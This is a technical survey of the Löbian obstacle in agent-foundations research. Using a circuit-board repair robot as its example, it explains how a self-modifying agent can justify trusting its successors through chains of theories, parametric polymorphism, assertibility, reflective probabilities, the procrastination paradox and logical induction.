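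5. $\Box\psi\to\Box p$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box\psi\to p$, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. $\psi$, from lines 1 and 6.
8. $\Box\psi$, by applying the second condition to line 7.
9. $p$, from lines 6 and 8.

Up to line 5, the argument shows only that if $\psi$ is provable, then $p$ is provable. With self-trust, it also shows that if $\psi$ is provable, then $p$ is true. This claim is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$, and $p$ follows.

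Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Let $p$ be a contradiction. Then $\Box p\to p$ means that $T$ proves no contradiction, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Adding self-trust as an axiom makes a theory inconsistent if the axiom covers the enlarged theory's own proofs. The theory can then prove every instance of $\Box p\to p$, and therefore every $p$, including "0 = 1". Ahrenbach finds the same problem in S5, the most common formal logic of knowledge. Its axioms include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and they imply that when an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes every statement count as something it knows. Ahrenbach concludes that S5 can't be a logic of knowledge for humans or human-like agents.

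### How the obstacle arises

Let $n$ range over all the boards that could reach the bench, including faulty ones. Write $R(n)$ for "the successor releases board $n$" and $W(n)$ for "board $n$ works". The robot may build the successor only if it can prove

$$\forall n\,\bigl(R(n)\to W(n)\bigr)$$

where $\forall n$ means "for every $n$". By reading the successor's program, it can prove that the successor moves the arm only when it has a proof:

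$$\forall n\,\bigl(R(n)\to\Box W(n)\bigr)$$

To get from the second statement to the first, the robot needs to infer truth from provability:

$$\forall n\,\bigl(\Box W(n)\to W(n)\bigr)$$

If $T$ proved this, it would prove $\Box W(n)\to W(n)$ for each individual board. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that each board works. But some of these boards are faulty, and a sound theory doesn't prove that a faulty board works. So if $T$ is sound, the robot can't complete the proof however long it searches, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

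The robot can't even rule out that its successor will release a board that the robot knows to be faulty. Suppose it has proved that board 18 is faulty and wants to prove that the successor will never find a proof that the board works. This would in effect require proving $T$'s consistency within $T$. If the robot could show that no such proof exists, $\Box W(18)\to W(18)$ would follow, because a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that board 18 works, contradicting the robot's proof that it is faulty.

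None of this is a reason to think the successor is dangerous. If $T$ is sound, every board the successor releases will work. An engineer who accepts that $T$ is sound can see this at once. The robot could too if it were allowed to act on anything except proofs in $T$, so the obstacle lies in what the robot can justify by its own standard.

The Löbian obstacle also prevents the robot from approving changes that nobody would question, such as an edit that makes the arm move twice as fast but leaves the theory and the rule for releasing boards unchanged. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment, and MIRI's summary of the paper describes the obstacle as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites". The robot has the same problem even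 if it makes no edit, because its present controller also releases boards only on proofs in $T$. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering rewriting itself can't affirm the soundness even of its current reasoning.

The argument blocks only the inference from "the successor has a proof" to "the board works", and the robot may know other things about the successor. Suppose the successor releases only boards that pass a fixed list of twelve measurements, and $T$ proves that any board that passes them works. Löb's theorem then doesn't stop the robot from approving the successor, even if the robot doesn't know which boards it will release. But this successor can't release a board that fails one of the measurements, even if it can prove by other means that the board works. The obstacle arises when the successor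 is free to use any proof in $T$, and that freedom makes a cleverer successor useful.

The other limit concerns the length of proofs. Real agents search only for proofs up to some length. For one board and one fixed length, the robot could in principle establish self-trust by checking every possible proof up to that length and finding either that one proves the board works or that none does. But it would then have done all the successor's work in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs whose length is bounded by a parameter, so limiting the search does not by itself give the robot a general argument for trusting its successor.

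### A chain of weaker theories

The robot can prove the soundness of a theory weaker than its own. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ consist of $T_0$ together with axioms which say that whatever $T_0$ proves about a number is true of that number:

$$\forall n\,\bigl(\Box_{T_0}\varphi(n)\to\varphi(n)\bigr)$$

There is one such axiom for each property $\varphi$ that the language can express. We define $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and $T_3$ from $T_2$. Unlike self-trust, these axioms don't lead to a contradiction, because the ones in each theory are only about the proofs of weaker theories.

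A robot that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because the step from "the successor has a proof in $T_2$" to "the board works" is an axiom of $T_3$. That successor can approve another that uses $T_1$, and so on.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Theories it can accept in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T_3$ | $T_2$, $T_1$, $T_0$ |
| Second | $T_2$ | $T_1$, $T_0$ |
| Third | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
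| Fourth | $T_0$ | none in this series |

Each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before. For example, in a game where a hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off, a theorem says that the player eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. $T_1$ can prove it for all heights, because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and it has an axiom that those proofs are correct. If a repair method were guaranteed to finish only by this theorem, the third robot could use it on every board, but the fourth could not prove in general that the method finishes.

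Few repairs depend on theorems like this. A fourth robot with a much faster processor would probably find more useful proofs in Peano arithmetic than the first robot found in $T_3$, so a weaker theory need not make it worse at repairs. The bigger problem is that the chain ends, because the fourth robot can't approve a successor that uses even the same theory, including its own unmodified self.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the sequence. A program that begins with $T_{100}$ and rewrites itself once an hour runs out of theories in just over four days. A program could also begin with a theory that contains the soundness axioms for all of $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$, but its first successor would have to use one particular theory from this list, say $T_{5000}$, which leaves only finitely many steps. The sequence still ends if the series is extended to infinite ordinals, because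 every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Some constructions let an infinite sequence of agents approve one another without falling below a set level of strength, but they need a more complicated relation between the theories than this one.

### Checking a successor's actions one at a time

The robot needed self-trust because it had to approve in advance every release the successor would ever make. Suppose instead that the successor doesn't control the arm. It only looks for proofs and sends them to the predecessor, which checks each one and then releases the board. Once the predecessor has checked a proof that board 17 works, it has a proof in $T$ of exactly that statement. It doesn't have to argue that provable statements are true, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. This arrangement removes the premise that the predecessor must approve the successor's general rule before seeing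 any of its results.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes an arrangement in which the second agent may only think and becomes a theorem-proving assistant. The paper suggests that the equivalent for a self-modifying machine might be a restriction on which parts of its code it may rewrite.

The assistant can still be much more intelligent than the predecessor, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. It might spend a week finding a million-line proof that the predecessor checks in a second. But it gains nothing from using a stronger theory, since the predecessor accepts only proofs in $T$. Every action also has to wait for the predecessor's check, which may be acceptable for circuit boards but would hardly suit an AI general in the middle of a war. And the predecessor can never hand over its role and switch itself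 off.

A related proposal is to check modifications instead of ordinary actions. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every change a program makes to itself must carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though it can inspect and modify itself. The designers can prove these properties in a stronger theory than the system uses, so the Löbian obstacle need not affect their proofs. It would affect the system if a change replaced the checker with another that accepts any proof in the same theory, because the system would again have to infer truth from provability to show that all later changes will be sound.

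Checking single actions also helps only if the predecessor judges each action by its immediate effects. Suppose the robot wants to order parts today for boards it will repair next week, and its rule requires a proof that the whole plan will keep faulty boards in the workshop. Next week it will release a board whenever it has checked a proof in $T$ that the board works. To approve the plan now, it has to prove that any board it releases will work, before it has seen any of those proofs. It therefore needs the same statement of self-trust about its own later checks, even though it has built no successor and kept full control of the arm.

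## Ways round the Löbian obstacle

The simplest response to the obstacle is to relax the standard of proof. The repair robot could release a board if it can prove that the board works, or prove that such a proof exists, or prove that a proof of *that* exists, and so on. A single condition $\theta(n)$ covers all these cases:

$$\theta(n)\leftrightarrow W(n)\lor\Box\theta(n)$$

As before, $W(n)$ means that board $n$ works and $\Box$ means "provable in $T$". The robot releases any board for which it can prove $\theta(n)$. The definition of $\theta(n)$ makes $\Box\theta(n)\to\theta(n)$ provable for every board, so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $\theta(n)$ for every board, and the robot releases them all, including the faulty ones.

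The proposals that avoid this result all leave some gap between what a successor proves and what its predecessor may conclude from the proof.

### An endless series of theories

The chain of weaker theories in the previous section came to an end after finitely many agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a series $U_0,U_1,U_2,\dots$ that never ends, in which each theory proves the next one sound. The first agent uses $U_0$, its successor uses $U_1$, and so on. Write $\Box_n$ for provability in $U_n$. The obvious construction starts with Peano arithmetic and gives each $U_n$ the axioms

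$$\Box_{n+1}\varphi\to\varphi$$

This fails because the theories are too similar. Raising every index in a $U_0$ proof by one turns it into a $U_1$ proof, and $U_0$ is strong enough to show this. So $U_0$ proves that if it is inconsistent, so is $U_1$. But $U_0$ also has an axiom that rules out a contradiction in $U_1$. It therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

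Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the series by adding a condition to each axiom:

$$\psi(n)\to\bigl(\Box_{n+1}\varphi\to\varphi\bigr)$$

Here $\psi(n)$ means that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Peano arithmetic can check this for any particular number. For example, it can prove that 17 does not encode such a proof, so the condition can be removed from the axioms of $U_{17}$. But it can't prove that $\psi(n)$ holds for every $n$, because that would prove ZFC consistent. Without this general statement, the step that raised all the indices fails.

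The repaired series is consistent if ZFC is. Suppose $U_0$ proved a contradiction. The first false line of the proof would have to be one of the new axioms, and such an axiom is false only if $\psi(0)$ holds and $U_1$ proves something false. The first false line of that second proof would require $\psi(1)$, and so on, so $\psi(n)$ would hold for every $n$ and ZFC would be consistent. This argument can be formalized in a theory only slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic. If $U_0$ were inconsistent, that theory could prove it, and so prove that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot do if ZFC is consistent.

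An agent that uses $U_0$ can therefore approve a successor that uses $U_1$, which can approve one that uses $U_2$, and so on forever. Every theory in the series includes Peano arithmetic, so no agent ever uses a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic.

However, these theories prove something false. $U_0$ can prove that if $\psi(n)$ held for every number, the series would be inconsistent, as the unconditional one was. It therefore proves that $\psi(n)$ fails for some number, which amounts to proving that ZFC is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent. $U_0$ is itself consistent, so some structures satisfy all its axioms, but the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … do not. The structures that do also contain "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary number, and one of these counts as the code of a contradiction in ZFC.

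A false theorem of this sort can affect what an agent does. Suppose someone offers to repair all the robot's boards as soon as a computer checking every possible proof in turn finds a contradiction in ZFC. A robot that uses $U_0$ can prove that the search will succeed and that the offer will therefore get the boards repaired, and it will wait for ever.

### The procrastination paradox

One might hope for a better condition than $\psi$, one that keeps the trust and loses the false theorem. The procrastination paradox shows that there isn't one. Suppose a goal requires someone to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. There is an endless series of agents, one for each time step. Agent $n$ uses a theory $U_n$ that proves $U_{n+1}$ sound, and it presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Write $B(n)$ for "agent $n$ presses the button". The rule is then

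$$B(n)\leftrightarrow\neg\,\Box_n\bigl(\exists m>n\;B(m)\bigr)$$

where $\exists m>n$ means "for some $m$ greater than $n$". Agent $n$ reasons as follows.

1. Agent $n+1$ follows the same rule, so either it presses the button or it has a proof in $U_{n+1}$ that an agent after it will.
2. $U_{n+1}$ is sound, so if it proves that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will.
3. In both cases, agent $n+1$ or an agent after it presses the button.
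4. There is therefore no need to press it now.

Every agent can go through the same steps, so none ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later agent will.

Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox*, from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, presents the general theorem, which Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved. In any infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, if each theory proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so the ordinary numbers satisfy none of them. In a nonstandard model, someone does press the button, but later than every step the agents will ever reach.

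The paradox depends on the difference between a consistent theory, which never proves a contradiction, and a sound one, which proves only truths. The agents in the button example never contradict themselves. After a million steps without a press, the claim that someone will press the button later still fits everything they have seen, so no observation could correct them and no check for contradictions would reveal the fault. A designer who knows only that a chain of successors reasons consistently therefore does not know whether it will ever achieve anything.

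A comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that its successor will pass the task on safely, but there is no proof that any agent will stop passing it on. If the series has to end, because the universe is finite or the first agent built in a countdown, some agent presses the button. In a chain that runs from $T_3$ down to $T_0$, for example, the last agent has no successor whose theory it can trust, so it presses the button itself.

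This can make the paradox look harmless. One commenter on the post asked why it needed solving and found it hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations, which seem very unlikely to occur. The usual answer is that a human sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal model that misses this hasn't captured how people reason, so it is a poor basis for confidence in an AI system's reasoning. It seems fair to treat the paradox as a test of theories of trust, not as a prediction of how real agents will behave. Real agents have deadlines, and with a deadline the worst outcome is that the task gets done at the last moment. But a method that approves endless series of successors has to be sound for endless series, and it isn't if it approves one in which the button is never pressed.

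### Trusting the next theory to be consistent

The theorem applies only if each theory proves the next one *sound*. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a series with a weaker link, which Fallenstein developed with Paul Christiano at the same workshop. Each theory is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

$$F_n=\mathrm{PA}+\bigl(\psi(n)\to\mathrm{Con}(F_{n+1})\bigr)$$

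$\mathrm{Con}(F_{n+1})$ states that $F_{n+1}$ is consistent, and $\psi(n)$ is the same condition as before. Each agent therefore accepts its successor's theory as consistent unless $n$ encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Any particular $n$ can be checked, so each $F_n$ proves that $F_{n+1}$ is consistent.

To show that these theories are themselves consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC contains a contradiction. Some smallest number $n$ then encodes one, so $\psi(n)$ is false, the extra axiom of $F_n$ has no effect, and $F_n$ is just Peano arithmetic. $F_{n-1}$ is Peano arithmetic with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to $F_0$. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, $F_0$ is consistent", or equivalently "if $F_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If $F_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would prove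 its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent too. Assuming ZFC is consistent, $F_0$ is therefore consistent. So are the other theories, because if $F_{n+1}$ were inconsistent, $F_n$ would prove both that $F_{n+1}$ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

These theories are also sound, unlike those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, because each adds to Peano arithmetic only the true statement that the next theory is consistent.

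An agent can trust some of its successor's proofs if it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the repair robot uses $F_0$ and its successor has proved in $F_1$ that board 17 works. If the board were faulty, a finite check of its circuit diagram and test readings would show this, and the result of that check would be provable in $F_1$. $F_1$ would then prove both that the board works and that it doesn't. $F_0$ proves that $F_1$ is consistent, so the robot can conclude that board 17 works. The argument covers every statement that a single counterexample would refute, which logicians call $\Pi_1$ statements. Fallenstein gives the example of an agent with the goal "do not destroy the world", provided that the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time.

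However, the argument fails for other kinds of goals, such as "someone will press the button at some time", which no single observation can refute. An agent that uses $F_n$ can't rely on its successor's proof that someone will press the button, so it presses the button itself. The series escapes the paradox because its agents can't delegate the task. If the task had a deadline, such as Friday, a finite check could settle whether someone pressed the button in time, so an agent could trust a proof that someone would.

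Each theory in the series is also slightly weaker than the one before, since $F_n$ can prove that $F_{n+1}$ is consistent and $F_{n+1}$ can't. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which can't keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories in the series have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that they all share the ordinal of Peano arithmetic but had not had time to check.

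### One theory with an unspecified number

In both series, a successor has to use a different theory from its predecessor. Another construction, parametric polymorphism, lets them use the same one. It adds a constant $\kappa$ to the language, which stands for a whole number that the theory does not specify. Call the resulting theory $K$. Its new axioms are

$$\kappa>0\;\to\;\bigl(\Box\varphi(\kappa)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\bigr)$$

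If $K$ proves something about $\kappa$, then it is true of $\kappa-1$, as long as $\kappa$ is positive.

A single proof by induction shows that the axioms hold whatever number $\kappa$ is. If $\kappa=0$, they require nothing, so the ordinary numbers satisfy $K$. If the ordinary numbers satisfy $K$ with $\kappa=5$, then everything $K$ proves is true when $\kappa$ is 5. The axioms require exactly this when $\kappa$ is 6, so they hold for 6 too. The same step leads from any number to the next.

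To see how this helps with delegation, suppose the repair robot acts only if it has a proof in $K$ that no faulty board will leave the workshop in the next $\kappa$ days, counting today. Tonight it wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same theory and rule. From tomorrow, the successor will act only if it has a proof that no faulty board will leave in the $\kappa$ days starting tomorrow. The new axioms let the robot conclude that no faulty board will leave in the first $\kappa-1$ of those days. If the robot also releases no faulty board today, that makes $\kappa$ days in all, as its own rule requires. If $\kappa$ is zero, the rule covers no days and is satisfied automatically. The robot can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve its own successor by the same argument.

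$K$ is sound in that anything it proves without mentioning $\kappa$ is true of the ordinary numbers, so it never proves that someone will press the button when nobody ever does. The reason is again a limit on delegation. Suppose an agent must prove that someone will press the button within $\kappa$ days from today. The agent can't rule out that $\kappa$ is zero, in which case someone has to press the button today, so it has to press the button itself.

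The construction's main drawback is that $\kappa$ has no clear meaning for the agent. It isn't the length of the robot's working life or anything else the robot could measure, and the robot can never establish that it is positive. We can see from outside that $\kappa$ may be as large as we like, so the boards are safe for any number of days, but the robot can express this guarantee only in terms of $\kappa$. It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory, rather than just use it to get past Löb's theorem.

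Fallenstein and Soares developed a related construction, model polymorphism. MIRI notes that it was peer-reviewed and presented at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar then applied it in HOL, a logical system for computer-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers their paper and two others.

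### What an agent may assert

The mathematician Nik Weaver took a different approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A statement is assertible, in his sense, if it has a perfect rational justification. This is broader than having a proof in some particular formal system. Write $\mathcal A(p)$ for "$p$ is assertible". Weaver's system accepts

$$p\to\mathcal A(p)$$

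which he calls capture, because anyone who has a proof of $p$ can recognise it as a proof and so has a justification for $p$. It leaves out the converse, $\mathcal A(p)\to p$, called release. Release would vouch for all justifications at once, including any that rely on release itself, and Weaver considers this circular.

The system also gives up the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so it doesn't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. These two restrictions protect it from the liar paradox. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ holds, then $L$ is not assertible, but by capture it is. The system therefore proves that $L$ is false. With release, it could then prove that $L$ is not assertible, which is what $L$ states, and contradict itself. With excluded middle, it would have to declare a contradiction assertible. Without either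 principle, the argument stops once the system has proved that $L$ is false.

Weaver adds an axiom that the system's main axioms are all assertible. The system can then go through any proof line by line and show that each line is assertible, since the axioms are and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. It thus proves

$$\Box p\to\mathcal A(p)$$

for all its own theorems at once, and it also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the conclusion is that $p$ is assertible, not that $p$ is true. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement, and never proves that one is assertible, or assertibly assertible, for any number of repetitions.

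To make use of this, an agent follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which $\mathcal A(p)$ is good enough reason for an action whenever $p$ is. The agent can then act on the knowledge that a proof exists without producing it. This deals with the naturalistic trust paradox, in which a machine can't act on an assistant's report of a proof, and with cases where accepting "provable" in place of "true" isn't enough. Suppose the robot has proved that, for each board in an endless series, it can prove that the board works. It may still be unable to prove that *all* the boards work. In Weaver's system, if each statement in the series is assertible, so is the statement about all of them. The robot might also prove "either board 17 works or it is provable that board 17 works" without being able to prove either half. Either half makes it assertible that the board works, so the robot may act.

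Weaver acknowledges that approving a successor's future actions is harder, because the box rule covers only one known statement at a time. To solve this, he gives the agents a series of constants $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ that decrease by one at each step. Agent $i$ acts only if it can prove that its action makes the goal $G$ assertible $\kappa_i$ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that $G$ will be achieved. Agent 1 reasons about agent 2 as follows.

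1. Agent 2 will take some action, and only with a proof that the action makes $G$ assertible $\kappa_2$ times over.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so it is assertible that this action has that effect.
3. By capture, it is also assertible that agent 2 takes the action.
4. It is therefore assertible that $G$ is assertible $\kappa_2$ times over, which makes $\kappa_1$ times in all.

This meets agent 1's standard, so agent 1 may activate agent 2, and agent 2 may activate agent 3 in the same way. All the agents reason in the same system. Their standards appear to become stricter, but Weaver considers them effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values.

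The constants can't all be ordinary whole numbers, because no sequence of those can decrease forever. The axioms about the constants are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. Weaver describes his solution as nonstandard and thinks a standard one is unlikely to exist unless someone changes the problem. He also assumes, without a separate proof, that his two theorems carry over to the system with the constants.

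The drawback is that agent 1 never proves that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible a number of times that nobody can specify. Weaver doesn't discuss the procrastination paradox in this setting. His argument requires agent 2 to take some action, and activating agent 3 seems to count, so it isn't obvious that the system excludes an endless series of agents that each only activate the next.

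### Probabilities that describe themselves

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. An agent could easily express trust if its language had a predicate "true" for which "$p$ is true" always agreed with $p$. The four started from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define such a predicate for its own language, because one could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in this theorem.

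They consider an assignment $P$ of probabilities to sentences, in a language with a symbol $\hat P$ that refers to the assignment itself. The agent can therefore have a probability for a statement about its own probabilities. The reflection principle requires that for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\bigl(a<\hat P(\varphi)<b\bigr)=1$$

If the agent gives $\varphi$ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does.

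The liar sentence becomes a sentence $L$ that states "$\hat P(L)<0.5$". If $P(L)$ were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this by the reflection principle, and therefore certain of $L$, so $P(L)$ would have to be 1. If $P(L)$ were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that $L$ is false, so $P(L)$ would have to be 0. That leaves exactly 0.5, which causes no contradiction. The agent is certain that its probability for $L$ lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 0.5, so any error about the exact value is smaller than any margin it could name. But it still gives a probability of one half to the false statement that the value is *below* 0.5.

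Tarski's theorem rules this out because truth has only two values. The liar sentence can consistently be given a probability between them, much as a reflective oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that an assignment of probabilities with this property exists.

The proof doesn't show how to compute the assignment, though logical inductors, which came later, are computable. In 2013 nobody had a design for an agent that would use the assignment. MIRI wrote only that the result gave "what seems to be" the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning.

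A more specific difficulty is that this probabilistic logic and the reflective oracles researchers derived from it are both subject to the procrastination paradox, according to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. In the post's oracle version, agent $i$ has to press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is less than 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. Let $q_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. If some $q_i$ were less than 1, $q_{i+1}$ would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent $i$ would then have to press the button, which would make $q_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every $q_i$ is 1. Every agent is then certain that a later one will press the button, so none of them has to, and the oracle's rules allow a solution in which none does.

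This problem arises because the usual rules for assigning probabilities to logical sentences allow an agent to be certain that someone will press the button at some time while giving probability zero to each of the infinitely many particular times. The small errors of the reflection principle do not cause it. The agent's beliefs are the probabilistic counterpart of the consistent but unsound theory, in which the press happens at a nonstandard time.

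Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents' utility functions so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference, and then trying to prove that agents with reflective oracles behave optimally. For example, suppose pressing the button at step $n$ is worth $0.9^n$ and never pressing it is worth nothing. Pressing it at step 0 is worth 1, and leaving it to a successor is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. This removes the paradox but also restricts what an agent can care about. A commenter under the post asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could last long enough to be almost as good as one that existed for ever. Anyone who answers no has a utility function that the restriction excludes.

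### Agents with a threshold

In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein treat the logical results as partial solutions in toy models. Besides its infinite series and unspecified numbers, the toy model is limited because its agents accept any action they can prove achieves their goal. They therefore seek a guaranteed threshold and do not try to maximise expected utility.

Suppose the repair robot can choose between two new controllers. One provably never releases a faulty board, but repairs only 5 boards a week. The other repairs 60 a week, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each week that a faulty board gets out. If a working board is worth 1 and a faulty board that gets out is worth −100, the faster controller has an expected weekly value of $60-0.1=59.9$. A robot that acts only on proof must reject it. If the robot's present controller repairs 40 boards a week and is also provably safe,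 the robot may still replace it with the slower one, because both pass the safety test and the test doesn't rank them.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't make this robot an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser has to know that handing over control is better than every alternative, including keeping it. The robot could adopt the goal of an expected value of at least 50 and look for a proof that a successor will reach it, but that proof wouldn't show that handing over is better if the robot might score 55 by itself.

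## Trust based on expected utility instead of proof

A robot that maximises expected utility can rank the controllers that the proof-based robot could not. Its present controller is worth 40 a week, the slow one 5 and the fast one 59.9, so it installs the fast one and accepts a small risk that a faulty board gets out. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in April 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning.

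A single board shows the difference. Let $W$ mean "board 17 works", let $P$ be the robot's probabilities and let $P'$ be its successor's. The robot fully trusts the successor's opinion of the board if, for every $q$,

$$P\bigl(W\mid P'(W)=q\bigr)=q$$

Suppose the robot thinks the successor is equally likely to settle on a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 for $W$. If the robot defers to the successor completely, its own probability for $W$ is $\tfrac12\cdot0.95+\tfrac12\cdot0.05=0.5$, so it still has no idea whether the board works. By contrast, a formal theory that proves the corresponding statement $\Box W\to W$ is already committed to $W$.

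Armstrong removed an obstacle, but he didn't prove that any agent trusts its successor. Deferring to the successor's opinions isn't enough, because the predecessor can choose to fix a later decision in advance instead of leaving it open. It trusts the successor only if no way of fixing the decision looks better than leaving it open, so proving trust requires showing when this condition holds.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

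An agent that can't foresee its successor's choices needs probabilities for facts it could in principle calculate, such as what a known program will do. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 to provide them. It treats each sentence as a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the agent's probability for the sentence. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the defining condition is that no trader that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for feasible computation) and takes bounded risks can make unlimited profit. Suppose every board from one supplier is faulty, but the price of "this board works" is 90 cents for each board. A trader that sells these shares makes 90 cents on each, so the prices must eventually fall.

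The familiar argument for obeying the laws of probability also involves bets. If an agent breaks these laws, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is guaranteed to lose money on. Demski and colleagues point out that this is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. But an agent with unfinished calculations has no sharp boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't, since some conclusions are harder to reach than others. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent be hard to exploit.

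There is a tiling theorem for an agent with such prices, in a very simple setting. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite series of choices. The function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of choices settles the utility to within any given margin. The agent remembers its past choices and takes whichever action has the higher expected utility. The theorem compares the agent with any program $B$ that can quickly calculate its own list of choices. For a fixed number of steps $c$, and in the limit of late times $t$,

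$$\mathbb E_t\bigl[U(\text{own choices})\bigr]\;\gtrsim\;\mathbb E_t\bigl[U(B\text{'s choices for } c \text{ steps, then own choices})\bigr]$$

The agent therefore comes to expect no gain from letting $B$ take over for a while. This formula rescales utility at each step because late choices make so little difference that the two sides would otherwise become equal trivially.

The proof assumes that the expected utility of "I act" approaches the expected utility of the particular action the agent takes. This has to hold for every possible record of the last $c$ choices, including records the agent would never produce by itself. There are $2^c$ possible records, over a thousand for $c=10$ and over a million for $c=20$. If $c$ grew over time, the agent might never have learned enough of these equalities at once to trust itself for the whole stretch.

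A more serious limitation is that $B$ can't react to which boards arrive or to the agent's own prices. The agent therefore learns to prefer its own judgement only over programs it could have simulated from start to finish, and the Vingean principle causes no difficulty in those cases.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* reviews nine problems with this theorem and tries to work around some of them. One problem not mentioned above is that the utility depends only on the agent's actions, so the theorem leaves out environments that contain a predictor of the agent. Another is that a later self that has forgotten something may judge actions without information the present self has. A third is that the agent gets no feedback about rewrites of its code that it never makes.

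In this second attempt, the agent chooses both an action and the program that will choose the next action, and it looks only one step ahead. The proof requires four assumptions.

- The expected utility of "I act" equals that of the particular action the agent will take.
- The environment is fair, so an action and a choice of next program are worth the same whichever program made them.
- The agent can calculate what any rival program would do next, and so can copy the rival's action without becoming the rival.
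- Given the action it will take, the agent's present expectations match what it expects its next self to expect.

An agent that judges actions only by what they cause can violate the first assumption. Suppose it repeatedly plays a guessing game against a perfect predictor and always loses. After each round, it sees that the other side of the coin would have won. It comes to expect 0.5 from either heads or tails, but 0 from "I choose". An evidential agent expects 0 from all three.

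The third assumption matters in an environment that rewards a particular dance. The agent only half remembers the steps, but another program can perform them perfectly. If the agent can look up the program's next movement, it can copy that movement without modifying itself. If it can't, it has a good reason to turn itself into that program, even though the environment is fair.

If all four assumptions hold and ties go to the maximiser, an expected utility maximiser keeps installing expected utility maximisers forever. The post calls this proof unsatisfactory because it uses exact equalities that logical inductors satisfy only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores by taking a random action, but an agent that never explores has no good basis for estimating the value of actions it doesn't take.

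A commenter pointed out that an inductor can't satisfy the fourth assumption for every sentence, because it never becomes certain of a true sentence that nobody can prove or disprove. The author replied that the proof only uses facts that are settled by the next step. This reply seems adequate, but the author later admitted being less confident that the property holds for all conditions.

### Policies without self-modification

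Demski and colleagues compare policies that include self-modification with policies that produce the same behaviour without it, to find out whether an agent would rather modify its later self than trust it.

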